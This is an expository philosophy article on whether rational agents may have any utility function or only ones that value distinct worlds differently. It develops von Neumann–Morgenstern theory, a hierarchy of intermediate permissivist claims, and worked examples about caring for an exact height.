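# Strong and Weak Permissivism about Rational Utility Functions

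## Worlds, preferences and utility functions

In decision theory, a utility function assigns numbers to the ways the world might be, with higher numbers for the ways an agent values more. Decision theorists combine these numbers with the agent's degrees of belief to work out which choices are rational for the agent. They mostly take the numbers as given. Permissivism about utility functions is a family of views about which utility functions a rational agent could have. Strong permissivists think a rational agent could have any utility function. Weak permissivists hold only that, for any two ways the world might be, some rational agent could value them differently.

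Suppose two worlds differ only in that an old oak on an island nobody ever visits stands for another century in one, while lightning brings it down next spring in the other. Rosa prefers the first world, and Karl, who likes clearings, prefers the second. They know all the same facts about both worlds, so neither is mistaken about the tree or the consequences of its fall. If either is irrational for this alone, the fault must lie in the preference itself, and it is hard to see what the fault would be. The difficult cases have the same structure but involve odder preferences, such as caring whether someone's height exceeds an exact figure or which day of the week a pain falls on.

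### Worlds and intrinsic concern

A world is a complete way things might be, one that settles every question the agent could care about. A world that results from a choice is also called an outcome. Everyday decision problems use much coarser outcomes. In *Decision Theory*, Thoma considers whether to spend a year living on a boat, and at first divides the outcomes only by whether a storm damages the boat. But a would-be sailor also cares about having enough money for the year, so "life on a boat, no storm damage" includes worlds that the sailor would rank far apart.

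A proposition is a set of worlds. The proposition that it will rain tomorrow is the set of all worlds in which it rains tomorrow, and it is true if the actual world is one of them. An agent's credence in a proposition is her degree of belief in it, from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true).

People want many things only for what those things lead to or indicate. In Spencer's (2022) example, from *Intrinsically Desiring the Vague*, a patient wants her cancer test to be negative only because she wants not to have cancer. Her concern with the test is instrumental, and her concern with the cancer is intrinsic. To tell the two apart, we can ask what happens if she learns for certain that she is healthy. She stops caring what the test showed, even if she never finds out, and Spencer holds that it would be irrational for her to go on caring. Similarly, skydivers stop caring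 who packed their parachute once they know that it will open.

The numbers that a utility function gives to worlds reflect intrinsic concern only. Schwarz, in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, imagines an agent with just two basic desires, to be free from pain and to be admired, who values the four combinations like this:

| | Admired | Not admired |
|---|---|---|
| In pain | 1 | −5 |
| Free from pain | 5 | 0 |

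How much this agent minds being in pain depends on what she believes. If her credence that she is admired, supposing she is in pain, is 0.9, then being in pain has a value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4. If that credence is only 0.1, the value is −4.4. These calculations follow the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's general rule that the value of a proposition is the average of the values of the ways it could be true, weighted by the agent's credence in each of them on the supposition that it is true. New information can therefore change her attitude to pain a great deal without changing the four numbers in the table, which are the subject of permissivism. Schwarz adds that any credences are compatible with any such table, so a strange table is not by itself a sign of strange beliefs.

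### From rankings to strengths

An agent strictly prefers one world to another if she finds it more desirable, and is indifferent between them if she finds them equally desirable. Her ranking is complete if, for any two worlds, she either strictly prefers one or is indifferent. It is transitive if, whenever she finds A at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, she finds A at least as good as C.

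Completeness is a demanding requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of comparing a world in which two more people learn to read with one in which two more people reach the age of sixty. Someone could reasonably have no view. Most decision theorists follow Jeffrey in requiring only that the gaps in a ranking can be filled without breaking any other rule.

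If there are finitely many worlds, any complete and transitive ranking of them can be represented by assigning higher numbers to preferred worlds. Numbers that represent only this order are ordinal utilities. They are not enough for decisions under risk, which also depend on the sizes of the differences in utility between worlds.

Thoma's boat example shows why the sizes of the differences between utilities matter, as well as the order of the outcomes. The would-be sailor might assign a utility of 200 to a year on a seaworthy boat, 20 to a year on an unseaworthy one, and 100 to staying at home, with a credence of 0.5 that the boat is seaworthy. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The boat's expected utility is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, which is more than 100, so the sailor should go. If the 200 were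 150 instead, the order of the three outcomes would be the same, but the boat's expected utility would be 85 and the sailor should stay at home.

Two people can also rank worlds identically but choose differently between lotteries. Rosa assigns the numbers 0, 1 and 2 to three worlds, and Karl assigns 0, 1 and 10 to the same three. Each must choose between the middle world for certain and a lottery with a 30% chance of the best world and a 70% chance of the worst. The lottery has an expected utility of 0.6 for Rosa, who chooses the middle world, and 3 for Karl, who chooses the lottery. Rosa would be indifferent between the two options if the chance of the best world were 50%, and Karl would be indifferent if it were 10%.

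Frank Ramsey pointed out in 1926 that choices under uncertainty reveal more about an agent's utilities than their order. John von Neumann later rediscovered the idea, and he and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler way to measure utility. Their method assigns 0 to the worst world and 1 to the best. The utility of the middle world is the chance of the best world at which the agent is indifferent between the middle world and a lottery over the other two. It is 1/2 for Rosa and 1/10 for Karl. Utilities are called cardinal when they represent the relative sizes of the gaps between worlds as well as their order.

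The choice of 0 and 1 for the end points was arbitrary. Rosa's 0, 1, 2 could just as well be 7, 10, 13. In general, if *u* represents an agent's preferences, then so does *a·u* + *b* for any positive number *a* and any number *b*. Because the probabilities in a lottery add up to 1, this change turns every expected utility *E* into *a·E* + *b*, which preserves the order of the options. Schwarz compares this with temperature. Since 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, it is meaningless to call one temperature "twice as warm" as the other, but comparisons between temperature differences hold on both scales.

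Rosa's utility of 1 and Karl's utility of 1 therefore do not represent the same amount of anything. Two people could share all their preferences, including those over lotteries, while one finds the best option wonderful and the other finds it barely tolerable. So when weak permissivists talk about valuing two worlds differently, they mean that a single agent assigns the two worlds unequal utilities. This is a real feature of the agent's values, because no positive linear rescaling can make unequal numbers equal.

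### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

Why should a rational agent rank lotteries by expected utility in the first place? Von Neumann and Morgenstern's answer, published in 1944, starts from conditions on preferences between lotteries:

- **Completeness.** Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If she finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, she finds A at least as good as C.
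- **Independence.** If she finds B at least as good as A, then she finds a lottery that yields B with some probability, and otherwise C, at least as good as the same lottery with A in place of B.
- **Continuity.** If B falls between A and C in her ranking, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good, for her, as B.

(They also assume that she treats a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries as equivalent to a simple one with the same overall chances.) The theorem is that, for a finite set of outcomes, an agent meets these conditions if and only if her preferences rank lotteries by the expected value of some utility function, and that this function is unique up to positive linear rescaling. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) includes a version of the proof checked in the proof assistant Lean 4.

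People dispute whether rationality demands all four conditions. The economist Maurice Allais gave a famous apparent counterexample to independence. Suppose one of a hundred numbered tickets will be drawn. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. If the prize on tickets 35 to 100 is then removed from both options, many of the same people prefer the option with a chance of $2,500, even though the two options had paid the same on the tickets that changed. Against continuity, some people say that no chance of death, however small, would be worth taking for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that they would presumably cross a road to pick up a $10 note, despite the small risk of being killed.

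These arguments concern how preferences fit together. None of the four conditions is about particular things such as money, death or oak trees, so an agent can satisfy them all whatever she wants. Thoma points out that expected utility theory rules out certain combinations of preferences but does not restrict the content of anyone's ends, so a philosopher who thinks that some ends are irrational in themselves will regard the theory as incomplete at best.

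The theorem also works in reverse. If we assign any numbers to a finite set of outcomes and rank lotteries by expected utility, the resulting preferences will satisfy every axiom. Someone who assigns 1 to outcomes with an odd number of stars and 0 to those with an even number satisfies the axioms just as someone who cares about her children does. This would establish strong permissivism, at least for finite sets, if practical rationality required only this kind of coherence. The axioms don't supply that premise, though David Hume, who held that no basic desire is contrary to reason, would have accepted something like it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the theory as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside questions about appropriate desires.

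### Two readings of utility

There is a long-running disagreement about whether utilities only summarize an agent's preferences or measure how strongly she desires each outcome. According to Okasha's *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2015), philosophers typically hold that utilities are psychologically real, while economists tend to treat them as representations of preference.

"Rational utility function" means something slightly different on each reading. Suppose that Karl, with his utilities of 0, 1 and 10, turns down the lottery with a 30% chance of the best world. If utility measures desire, Karl can still have those utilities. His choice is irrational because it doesn't fit the strength of his desires, but his utility function may be rational. If utility summarises preference, his refusal shows that those weren't his utilities, and if his preferences break the axioms, he has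 no utility function. In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Easwaran (2014) calls the summary view orthodox and says that it makes the match between an agent's preferences and her expected utilities a conceptual truth. On the older "naive" view, they ought to match but might not. Calling a utility function rational therefore means, on the summary reading, that a rational agent could have the preferences it summarises, and on the measure reading, that a rational agent could have desires of those relative strengths.

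The debate is unresolved. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, argues that even people who want decision theory to explain choices in everyday psychological terms should side with the economists and interpret preference behaviourally. But interpreting preference this way is awkward for discussing permissivism, for two reasons that Schwarz points out. First, an agent who takes one of two options might prefer it, or might be indifferent and have picked at random, and the choice looks the same either way. This is a serious limitation when asking whether rationality ever requires indifference. Second, being offered a choice changes what people believe. Someone invited to choose between peace in Syria and a lottery over peace in Syria and the ability to play the piano would have to revise her beliefs about the world drastically before answering. A choice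 between two entire worlds is stranger still. It is safer to understand preference as most philosophers do, as a judgement about which of two things is more desirable, and to treat choices as evidence of that judgement.

On either reading, utility is not the same as pleasure or the agent's own good. A soldier who chooses a painful death to save her comrades may be doing what has the highest utility for her, in the sense that it is what she most wants. The term can be confusing because many writers use "utility" to mean a person's good. Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, says this usage has caused damage in economics since the middle of the twentieth century, and wants it dropped.

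### Morality and evidence

We can also say that an outcome has high utility for someone without approving of her desire for it. Schwarz describes someone whose abusive partner has manipulated her into wanting, above all, to please him. Her actions may serve her desires perfectly well, but an onlooker can still think that she should have different desires. Similarly, a person who wants others to suffer, and who pursues that end with consistent preferences and accurate beliefs, is wicked, but whether she is also irrational is a separate question. A permissivist can say that she isn't irrational without excusing her. Some philosophers think that immoral ends are irrational, but that claim needs a separate argument.

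Epistemologists also debate "permissivism", but about belief. Smith (2023), in *Permissivism*, introduces the debate by asking whether, after weeks of complicated testimony, the evidence makes exactly one opinion about a defendant's guilt rational, or whether two jurors could disagree without either being unreasonable. Unlike the jurors, who may differ over what is true despite sharing their evidence, Rosa and Karl agree about everything that is true of the two worlds and differ over which is better. Since any credences can be combined with any values, a philosopher could consistently hold that evidence always fixes a single rational credence while allowing people to value worlds however they like, or hold the reverse.

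## The strong claim, the weak claim and the claims between them

Let *W* be the set of all worlds, and let *R* be the set of utility functions that some possible rational agent has. Strong permissivism is the claim that *R* contains every function *u* from *W* to the real numbers:

∀*u* (*u* ∈ *R*)

Weak permissivism is the claim that, for any two distinct worlds *w* and *v*, *R* contains at least one function that gives them different numbers:

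∀*w* ∀*v* (if *w* ≠ *v*, then ∃*u* ∈ *R* such that *u*(*w*) ≠ *u*(*v*))

We test the strong claim by picking a whole utility function and looking for a rational agent who has it. We test the weak claim by picking two worlds and looking for a rational agent who values them differently. How she values the other worlds doesn't matter, and a different agent may be needed for another pair. Suppose some rational agents cared only about being free from pain, the rest cared only about being admired, and there were just four worlds, one for each combination of the two. Every agent would be indifferent between some of these worlds. But any two of the four differ in pain or admiration, so some rational agent would value them differently.

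Weak permissivism is false only if rationality requires indifference between two different worlds. It could therefore be true even if all rational agents had to share a single set of values, as long as those values ranked no two worlds equally. A philosopher who thinks that rationality requires everyone to prefer less pain to more denies strong permissivism, which a single irrational utility function is enough to refute. Her view is compatible with weak permissivism, because it requires everyone to prefer the world with less pain rather than to be indifferent.

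### Three heights

Suppose there are just three worlds, which differ only in whether one person is 179, 180 or 181 cm tall. We can write a utility function on them as three numbers in that order. Suppose also that the only rational functions are those of the form *a* + *b* × height, for any numbers *a* and *b*. Rational agents can then want the person to be taller (*b* > 0) or shorter (*b* < 0), or not care (*b* = 0), but every centimetre has to make the same difference to them.

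Weak permissivism is true here. With *a* = −179 and *b* = 1, the function is (0, 1, 2), which gives all three worlds different values. But strong permissivism is false, because no rational agent has the function (0, 1, 0), which would belong to someone who wants the person to be exactly 180 cm tall. If the first and last worlds have the same value, then *a* + 179 × *b* = *a* + 181 × *b*, so *b* = 0 and the middle world has that value too. The utility of 180 cm must be halfway between the other two, which excludes most triples, including Karl's 0, 1 and 10.

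This rule requires every rational agent to be indifferent between a height of 180 cm for certain and an even chance of 179 or 181 cm. That is an indifference between lotteries, and weak permissivism is a claim only about worlds, so the rule is consistent with it.

### From strong to weak in four steps

Three claims lie between the strong claim and the weak one. Each claim in the table implies the one below it, though the first implication holds only with a small restriction. The names of the middle three are only labels.

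| Claim | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Strong permissivism | Any utility function can belong to a rational agent | ∀*u*: *u* ∈ *R* |
| Ranking permissivism | Any complete and transitive ranking can belong to a rational agent | For every ranking, ∃*u* ∈ *R* that orders the worlds in the same way |
| Propositional permissivism | For any proposition *p* true at some worlds and false at others, a rational agent could want *p* to be true for its own sake and want nothing else | ∀*p* ∃*u* ∈ *R*: *u* = 1 where *p* is true and 0 elsewhere |
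| Two-way preference | A rational agent could prefer either of any two worlds to the other | ∀*w* ≠ *v* ∃*u* ∈ *R*: *u*(*w*) > *u*(*v*) |
| Weak permissivism | A rational agent could value any two worlds differently | ∀*w* ≠ *v* ∃*u* ∈ *R*: *u*(*w*) ≠ *u*(*v*) |

Strong permissivism implies ranking permissivism for every ranking that real numbers can represent. Some utility function represents each such ranking, and by the strong claim some rational agent has that function. Real numbers can represent every ranking of finitely many worlds but not every ranking of infinitely many, and the strong claim implies nothing about the rankings they can't represent.

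The reverse implication fails because a ranking leaves the sizes of the gaps open. Suppose that rational agents could put three worlds in any order but had to space them evenly. Rosa's 0, 1, 2 would then be rational and Karl's 0, 1, 10 would not, even though they rank the worlds identically. (A ban on unbounded utilities would also spare every ranking that numbers can represent, since we can always squeeze the numbers into a bounded range without changing their order.)

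Ranking permissivism implies the next weaker claim, which is about propositions. For any proposition *p*, one ranking puts all the worlds where *p* is true level with one another and above all the other worlds, which are also level with one another. This ranking is complete and transitive, so some rational agent has it, and she wants *p* and nothing else.

The weaker claim doesn't entail the stronger one. Suppose that a rational agent could have only one all-or-nothing concern, so that her utility function took at most two values. Given three worlds *A*, *B* and *C*, six propositions are true at some worlds and false at others, and for each of the six, a rational agent could care only that it be true. But nobody could rationally prefer *A* to *B* and *B* to *C*, because that takes three values.

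Propositional permissivism implies that, for any two worlds *w* and *v*, a rational agent may prefer either one to the other. Let *p* be true only at *w*. Someone who wants only *p* prefers *w* to every other world, including *v*, and the same argument works with *v* in place of *w*. The argument requires that the agent want *p* to be true. Spencer counts someone as caring about whether *p* if she desires either *p* or its negation, and the argument fails if the agent need only care in that sense. Suppose there are only two worlds and all rational agents prefer the first. They care about whether the first is actual and about whether the second is, so every proposition has someone who cares about it, but no rational agent prefers the second world.

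The example of the three heights shows that two-way preference doesn't imply propositional permissivism. For any two of the heights, some rational agents prefer the taller and others the shorter, but none of them cares only whether the person is 180 cm tall.

The last step is trivial, since preferring one world to another means valuing them differently. The converse fails if we change the height example so that *b* has to be positive. All rational agents then want the person to be taller, so they value any two of the worlds differently, but none prefers 179 cm to 180 cm.

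### "Bouletic permissivism"

In a handout for a 2022 talk, Spencer defines "bouletic permissivism" as a view with two halves: "Every proposition is consequential; every utility function is rational." ("Bouletic" means having to do with desire.) A proposition is consequential if it is rational to desire either it or its negation intrinsically. Spencer also equates the two halves in the published paper, which describes a view often associated with Hume, that it is rational to care intrinsically about any proposition. A footnote adds that, in terms of utility functions, this is the view that every utility function is rational.

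These are two different claims. If rational agents could have only one all-or-nothing concern, every proposition true at some worlds and false at others would be consequential, but (0, 1, 2) would not be a rational utility function. The definition of "consequential" doesn't even require that the agent care about nothing else, so the first half of Spencer's view is, if anything, weaker than propositional permissivism. (Strictly, the second half doesn't imply the first either. No utility function represents a concern with a proposition that is true at every world, because there is no world without it to compare. Spencer treats such propositions as a matter of bookkeeping.)

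A philosopher could have a principled reason to accept the first half and reject the second. Hubin (1991), in *Irrational Desires*, calls a desire intrinsically irrational only if the fault depends on nothing outside the desire. If someone's desire is irrational only because of her other desires, it isn't intrinsically irrational, and another person could have it without fault. So we could hold that no desire is intrinsically irrational and still think that some combinations of desires are irrational. A utility function represents everything an agent cares about, so it can be irrational as a combination even if each desire behind it is fine.

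Spencer's target is Andrew Bacon's *Vagueness and Thought* (2018), which on Spencer's account already contains a version of both permissivist claims. Bacon thinks some complete possibilities agree on every precise matter, such as how many hairs Harry has, and differ only on vague ones, such as whether he is bald. Bacon holds that rational agents must value such possibilities equally, so he denies the weak claim for these possibilities. For precise matters, he is as permissive as a strong permissivist.

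Spencer first states this permissive part as the claim that it is rational to care intrinsically about any precise proposition. The later version, that any utility function that ignores vague differences is rational, is stronger for the same reason as before. The change does little harm to Spencer's argument, which is mainly directed at the required indifference.

### With which credences?

The definition of *R* leaves the agent's beliefs open. On what we can call the free-credence reading, a function is in *R* if a rational agent could have it together with some credences or other. On the any-credence reading, it is in *R* only if a rational agent could have it together with any rational credences:

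- Free-credence strong permissivism: ∀*u* ∃*c*, a rational agent could have both *u* and *c*.
- Any-credence strong permissivism: ∀*u* ∀*c*, a rational agent could have both *u* and *c*.

Here *c* ranges over rational credence functions. We can divide each of the weaker claims in the same way.

Schwarz's view in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, that any credences are compatible with any intrinsic utilities, fits the any-credence reading. His reason comes from Hume. Beliefs are about what the world is like, while basic desires are about what we want it to be like, and two people could agree about either one and disagree about the other. It does sound odd to say that someone desires what she is already certain of. If Rosa becomes certain that the oak will stand, we might stop saying that she wants it to. But she can still value the worlds where it stands more highly than the worlds where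 it falls, and her utility function represents those values.

Schwarz's *A desire that thwarts decision theory* presents a harder case for the any-credence reading. Suppose an agent assigns utility 2 to not maximising expected utility and utility 1 to an apple, and knows this about herself. She has to choose between an apple and a banana.

- If only the apple maximised expected utility, it would be worth 1 and the banana would be worth 2, so the apple wouldn't maximise.
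- If only the banana maximised, the apple would be worth 1 + 2 = 3 and the banana nothing, so the banana wouldn't maximise.
- If both maximised, the apple would be worth 1 and the banana nothing, so they wouldn't both maximise.

Schwarz concludes that at least one of the options has no well-defined expected utility.

The contradiction depends on what she believes about her own desires. If she is instead wrongly certain that she wants only apples, she thinks that choosing the apple would maximise expected utility and choosing the banana wouldn't. The apple is then worth 1 to her and the banana 2, so there is no contradiction. If a rational agent can be this wrong about her own desires, her utility function is in *R* on the free-credence reading but not on the any-credence reading. Schwarz suspects that the problem arises even when agents aren't certain of their desires. If so, it would affect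 many credence functions besides those of fully self-aware agents.

The word "possible" in the definition also matters. Hubin discusses the philosopher Richard Brandt's proposal that a desire is irrational if the person would lose it after repeatedly and vividly picturing the relevant facts. A squeamish diner's desire for tripe might not survive a vivid awareness of where tripe comes from, but a butcher's might. (Hubin replies that the diner still has a reason to order it.) Under Brandt's test, many actual people could have irrational desires without any function being removed from *R*, as long as each function has some possible owner who would keep it. Permissivism is therefore hard to refute by pointing to people with foolish desires, because a counterexample has to be a function that would be irrational in anyone.

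In what follows "rational" has the free-credence sense unless credences come up.

### What would close the gap

A weak permissivist who wants to reach the strong claim has to add something. With finitely many worlds, it is enough to add that *R* contains the constant functions and that we stay inside *R* when we

1. add two functions in *R*,
2. multiply a function in *R* by any number, or
3. multiply two functions in *R* together, world by world.

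The proof needs nothing beyond these conditions and the definition of weak permissivism. Fix a world *w*. For every other world *v*, weak permissivism gives us a function *g* in *R* with *g*(*w*) ≠ *g*(*v*). Shift and rescale it:

*f*(*x*) = (*g*(*x*) − *g*(*v*)) / (*g*(*w*) − *g*(*v*))

This is still in *R* and equals 1 at *w* and 0 at *v*. There is one such *f* for each world *v* other than *w*. Their product is 1 at *w*, where every factor is 1, and 0 at every other world, where at least one factor is 0. So *R* contains this product, and by the same argument it contains a corresponding function for every other world. Any utility function is a sum of these functions, each multiplied by the utility function's value at the corresponding world. Therefore *R* contains every utility function.

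With the three heights, the factors for 180 cm are height − 179 and 181 − height:

| | 179 cm | 180 cm | 181 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the person taller | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Wants the person shorter | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Product | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The sum of the two functions represents the preferences of someone who doesn't care about the person's height, and their product represents those of the person whom the original rule excluded. The functions *a* + *b* × height include the constants and meet conditions 1 and 2, so the argument fails without products.

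### Are the conditions plausible?

A constant utility function represents someone who is indifferent between all worlds. A philosopher who thinks that rationality requires everyone to mind pain will call this person irrational. But the proof hardly depends on whether constant functions are rational, because it uses them mainly to move the zero point of a scale, which is arbitrary.

Multiplying by a positive number only changes the unit. Multiplying by −1 reverses all of an agent's preferences, so condition 2 implies that every rational agent has a possible rational opposite. If it is rational to want less pain for its own sake, then it is also rational to want more. Critics of Hume deny claims like this. Condition 2 and weak permissivism together imply two-way preference, because if a rational agent values *w* and *v* differently, she prefers one and her opposite prefers the other.

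Adding utilities represents weighing one concern against another. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the utility of a flat is the sum of numbers for its size, location and cost. Condition 1 implies that if one rational agent could care only about size and another only about location, a third could care about both. Together with rescaling, it also implies that she could give them any relative weight. This seems reasonable in most cases, and it would be odd if two sensible concerns became irrational merely because one person had both. Schwarz's apple case is a possible exception, because a contradiction arises when one self-aware agent both likes apples and wants not to maximise expected utility. Liking apples causes no trouble alone. Arguably, neither does the other desire, although someone who knew it was her only basic desire would find that all her options tied and that she could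 never get what she wanted.

On a finite set of worlds, propositional permissivism implies the strong claim if sums and positive rescalings of rational utility functions are also rational. Karl's (0, 1, 10), for example, is (0, 1, 0) plus ten times (0, 0, 1), and each of these belongs to an agent with a single all-or-nothing concern. So with finitely many worlds, the two halves of Spencer's bouletic permissivism are equivalent if rational agents can combine any concerns in any proportions.

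Products of utility functions are harder to interpret. If one agent wants only to be admired and another wants only to be free from pain, and each counts success as 1 and failure as 0, the product describes someone who wants both together and values neither alone. This desire may be unusual, but it is easy to understand. Schwarz, in *The absence of a logic of desire*, would like to be beaten up and receive a billion dollars in compensation, but has no desire to be beaten up. Wanting a combination therefore doesn't require wanting each part.

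One might object that rational concerns should be separable, meaning that more of a good thing should be an improvement whatever else is true. The both-or-nothing agent breaks this rule because admiration is worthless to her when she is in pain. But *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* suggests treating separability as a test of whether we have identified someone's basic desires correctly. On that view, she has a single basic desire for admiration and freedom from pain together, and we were wrong to list them as two.

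Products of graded concerns can also look ordinary. In an exercise in the same book, someone's utility is her wealth multiplied by her height. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so she ranks all combinations of wealth and height the same way as someone whose utility is the sum of their logarithms. The two people differ only over risk. With height held fixed, the first prefers an even chance of £10,000 or £40,000 to £20,000 for certain, while the second is indifferent.

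The main difficulty is that the result of multiplying utility functions depends on where we put the zero. Suppose an agent wants the person to be taller, and we multiply her utility function by itself. If we set her zero at 179 cm, her utilities for 179, 180 and 181 cm are (0, 1, 2) and the result is (0, 1, 4), which represents someone who also wants the person to be taller. If we set it at 180 cm, her utilities are (−1, 0, 1) and the result is (1, 0, 1), which represents someone who wants the person to be any height except 180 cm. Both choices of zero represent her preferences equally well, so condition 3 has to cover both. Reversing the second result gives the preferences of someone who wants the person to be exactly 180 cm tall.

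So condition 3 is a substantial addition to the weak claim. Anyone who thinks it irrational to care about a height of exactly 180 cm, but fine to want people to be taller or shorter, has no reason to accept the condition.

Another way to close the gap uses lotteries instead of products. Suppose that *R* contains the constants and meets conditions 1 and 2. If *R* leaves out some function on a finite set of worlds, then by linear algebra two different lotteries over those worlds have equal expected utility for every rational agent. In the example of the three heights, these were 180 cm for certain and an even chance of 179 or 181 cm. So if we extend weak permissivism to lotteries, and hold that for any two different lotteries some rational agent prefers one of them, strong permissivism follows without any multiplication. This may be the more natural route for someone who dislikes required indifference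 in general, but she would have to extend that dislike from worlds to lotteries.

### Infinitely many worlds

Now let the person's height be anything from 150 to 200 cm, with one world for each exact height. The proof no longer works, because singling out one height would take infinitely many factors. Suppose the rational utility functions are the polynomials in height, such as 3 × height − 7 or height². These include the constants, and adding or multiplying two polynomials gives another polynomial. Weak permissivism is true in this case, since height itself is a polynomial and takes different values at any two heights. But strong permissivism is false, because many functions are not polynomials.

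The conditions do give us a result about approximation. By the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, if a set of continuous functions on such an interval contains the constants, meets the three conditions and, for any two points, includes a function that takes different values at them, then it contains functions as close as we like to any continuous function. Suppose someone's utility rises linearly from 0 at 150 cm to 1 at 180 cm and then falls linearly. Her function has a corner at the top, so it isn't a polynomial, but some polynomial stays within 0.001 of it at every height. An agent with that polynomial as her utility function would rank any two lotteries the same way as the first person if their expected utilities under the original function differ by more than 0.002.

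The theorem doesn't cover utility functions that jump, such as one that assigns 0 to every height below 180 cm and 1 to every height from 180 cm upwards. Any function that stays within 0.4 of this one is at most 0.4 just below 180 cm and at least 0.6 at 180 cm, so it must jump too, which no polynomial does. The same argument works for any margin smaller than one half. A philosopher could therefore accept weak permissivism and all the conditions of the finite proof, and still hold that nobody can rationally care only about whether a person is at least 180 cm tall.

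## Caring about an exact height

Few people would object to somebody who wants to be taller. It is stranger to want to be at least 180 cm tall but not care, if one is shorter than that, whether one is 150 cm or 179.9 cm. We can see why by comparing four people who care only about their own height, and for its own sake. Their possible heights range from 150 to 200 cm, and their utilities from 0 to 1.

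- Lina values every centimetre equally: *u*(*h*) = (*h* − 150)/50.
- Petra wants to be close to 180 cm: *u*(*h*) = e^(−(*h* − 180)²/50). This is 1 at 180 cm, about 0.61 at 175 or 185 cm, and about 0.14 at 170 or 190 cm.
- Jonas wants to be at least 180 cm tall: *u*(*h*) = 0 if *h* < 180, and 1 if *h* ≥ 180.
- Edda wants to be exactly 180 cm tall: *u*(*h*) = 1 if *h* = 180, and 0 otherwise.

Lina and Petra have graded concerns, which change gradually with height. Jonas and Edda have sharp concerns, with a jump at an exact point.

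Suppose each of them is 179.99 cm tall and could grow to 180.01 cm, a difference of a fifth of a millimetre. Lina gains 0.0004 and Jonas gains 1. Petra gains nothing because both heights are equally far from 180 cm, and Edda gains nothing because neither is the exact height she wants.

Each person's scale is her own, so we can't compare these numbers directly, but we can compare the risks they would take. Imagine a drug that usually brings people to 180.01 cm but sometimes shrinks them to 150 cm. Lina takes it only if the risk of shrinking is below about 1 in 1,500. Jonas takes it at any risk short of certainty, because 150 cm is no worse for him than 179.99 cm. Petra refuses it however small the risk, and Edda doesn't mind either way.

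Here is another choice, between a height of 178 cm for certain and an even chance of 172 or 186 cm:

| | 178 cm for certain | Even chance of 172 or 186 cm | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lina | 0.56 | 0.58 | The gamble |
| Petra | 0.92 | 0.38 | 178 cm |
| Jonas | 0 | 0.5 | The gamble |
| Edda | 0 | 0 | Indifferent |

Lina and Jonas make the same choice here. If we raise the certain height to 179.5 cm, which is worth 0.59 to Lina, she changes her mind and Jonas doesn't.

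### When the height is uncertain

Nobody knows her height exactly. Suppose that after reading a tape measure, Jonas's credences about his height follow a normal distribution centred on the reading, with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. His expected utility is then his credence that he is at least 180 cm tall. For a reading *m*, this is

Φ((*m* − 180)/0.5)

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most *x*. It is about 0.02 at a reading of 179 cm, 0.16 at 179.5, 0.5 at 180, 0.69 at 180.25, 0.84 at 180.5 and 0.98 at 181. There is no jump in this curve. Someone who saw only how Jonas chooses between readings, and between gambles over readings, could easily think he had a graded concern.

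Sven, by contrast, has a utility of Φ((*h* − 180)/0.1) for his true height. His concern is graded, but about 95% of the rise happens within 2 mm of 180 cm. With the same tape measure, a reading of 180.25 cm has an expected utility of 0.688 for Sven and 0.691 for Jonas, and at no reading do the two differ by more than 0.005. The difference is larger with a more precise instrument. If the standard deviation is 0.05 cm, a reading of 180.05 cm has an expected utility of 0.84 for Jonas and 0.67 for Sven. But for any instrument with some error, there is a graded concern steep enough to produce almost the same choices as Jonas's.

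A sharp concern can also look exactly like Lina's gentle one. In *Expected Utility without Utility* (1995), Castagnoli and Li Calzi point out that we can read a lottery's expected utility as the probability that it outperforms another, independent lottery. In *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions* (2000), Bordley and LiCalzi reach a similar result from the statistician Leonard Savage's axioms for choices without given probabilities. An agent who obeys these axioms chooses as if to maximise the probability of meeting an uncertain target.

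For example, Mara wants only to be at least as tall as a certain medieval queen was. She thinks the queen's height is equally likely to be anywhere between 150 and 200 cm, and that her own height is no evidence about it. The probability that a height of *h* is enough is (*h* − 150)/50, which is Lina's utility function. So Mara and Lina make the same choices between heights, although Mara's concern is all-or-nothing. When archaeologists measure the queen's skeleton and announce that she was 180 cm tall, Mara starts choosing as Jonas does, but Lina's choices don't change.

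Edda's concern is harder to detect. After a reading of 180 cm with the ordinary tape measure, the probability that she is within a tenth of a millimetre of 180 cm is about 1.6%, and within a hundredth of a millimetre about 0.16%. The probability that she is exactly 180 cm is zero, as it is for any single height when credence is spread continuously. If all her options are like this, they all have an expected utility of zero, and Edda acts like someone who doesn't care about anything.

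Her concern can affect a choice only if she can learn her exact height or fix it. If she gives a credence of one in a million to a genie's promise to make her exactly 180 cm tall, she will prefer the genie to any drug with a continuous spread of results. (Jonas, on the other hand, rarely needs to decide whether exactly 180 cm is tall enough. Moving that single height to the other side of his line would change none of his choices between continuous gambles.)

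People may not have exact heights. In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) mentions arguments that even physical facts are coarser than the real numbers we use to measure them. If so, Edda might do better to want something countable, such as owning exactly 180 stamps, which can easily have a positive probability.

### Jumps and the axioms

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms allow all four utility functions. Their continuity condition is about small changes in probability, whereas Jonas's jump responds to a small change in height. *The Smooth Value of Lumpy Goods*, an essay on preferences with steps in them, illustrates the difference with Teddy, who spends his leisure time watching half-hour television shows. Teddy prefers two hours of leisure to an hour and a half, but is indifferent between an hour and a half and any longer period short of two hours. According to the essay, this is not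 irrational, but it would be irrational for Teddy to prefer two hours to an hour and a half and yet always reject a gamble on two hours with some risk of getting only one, however small the risk.

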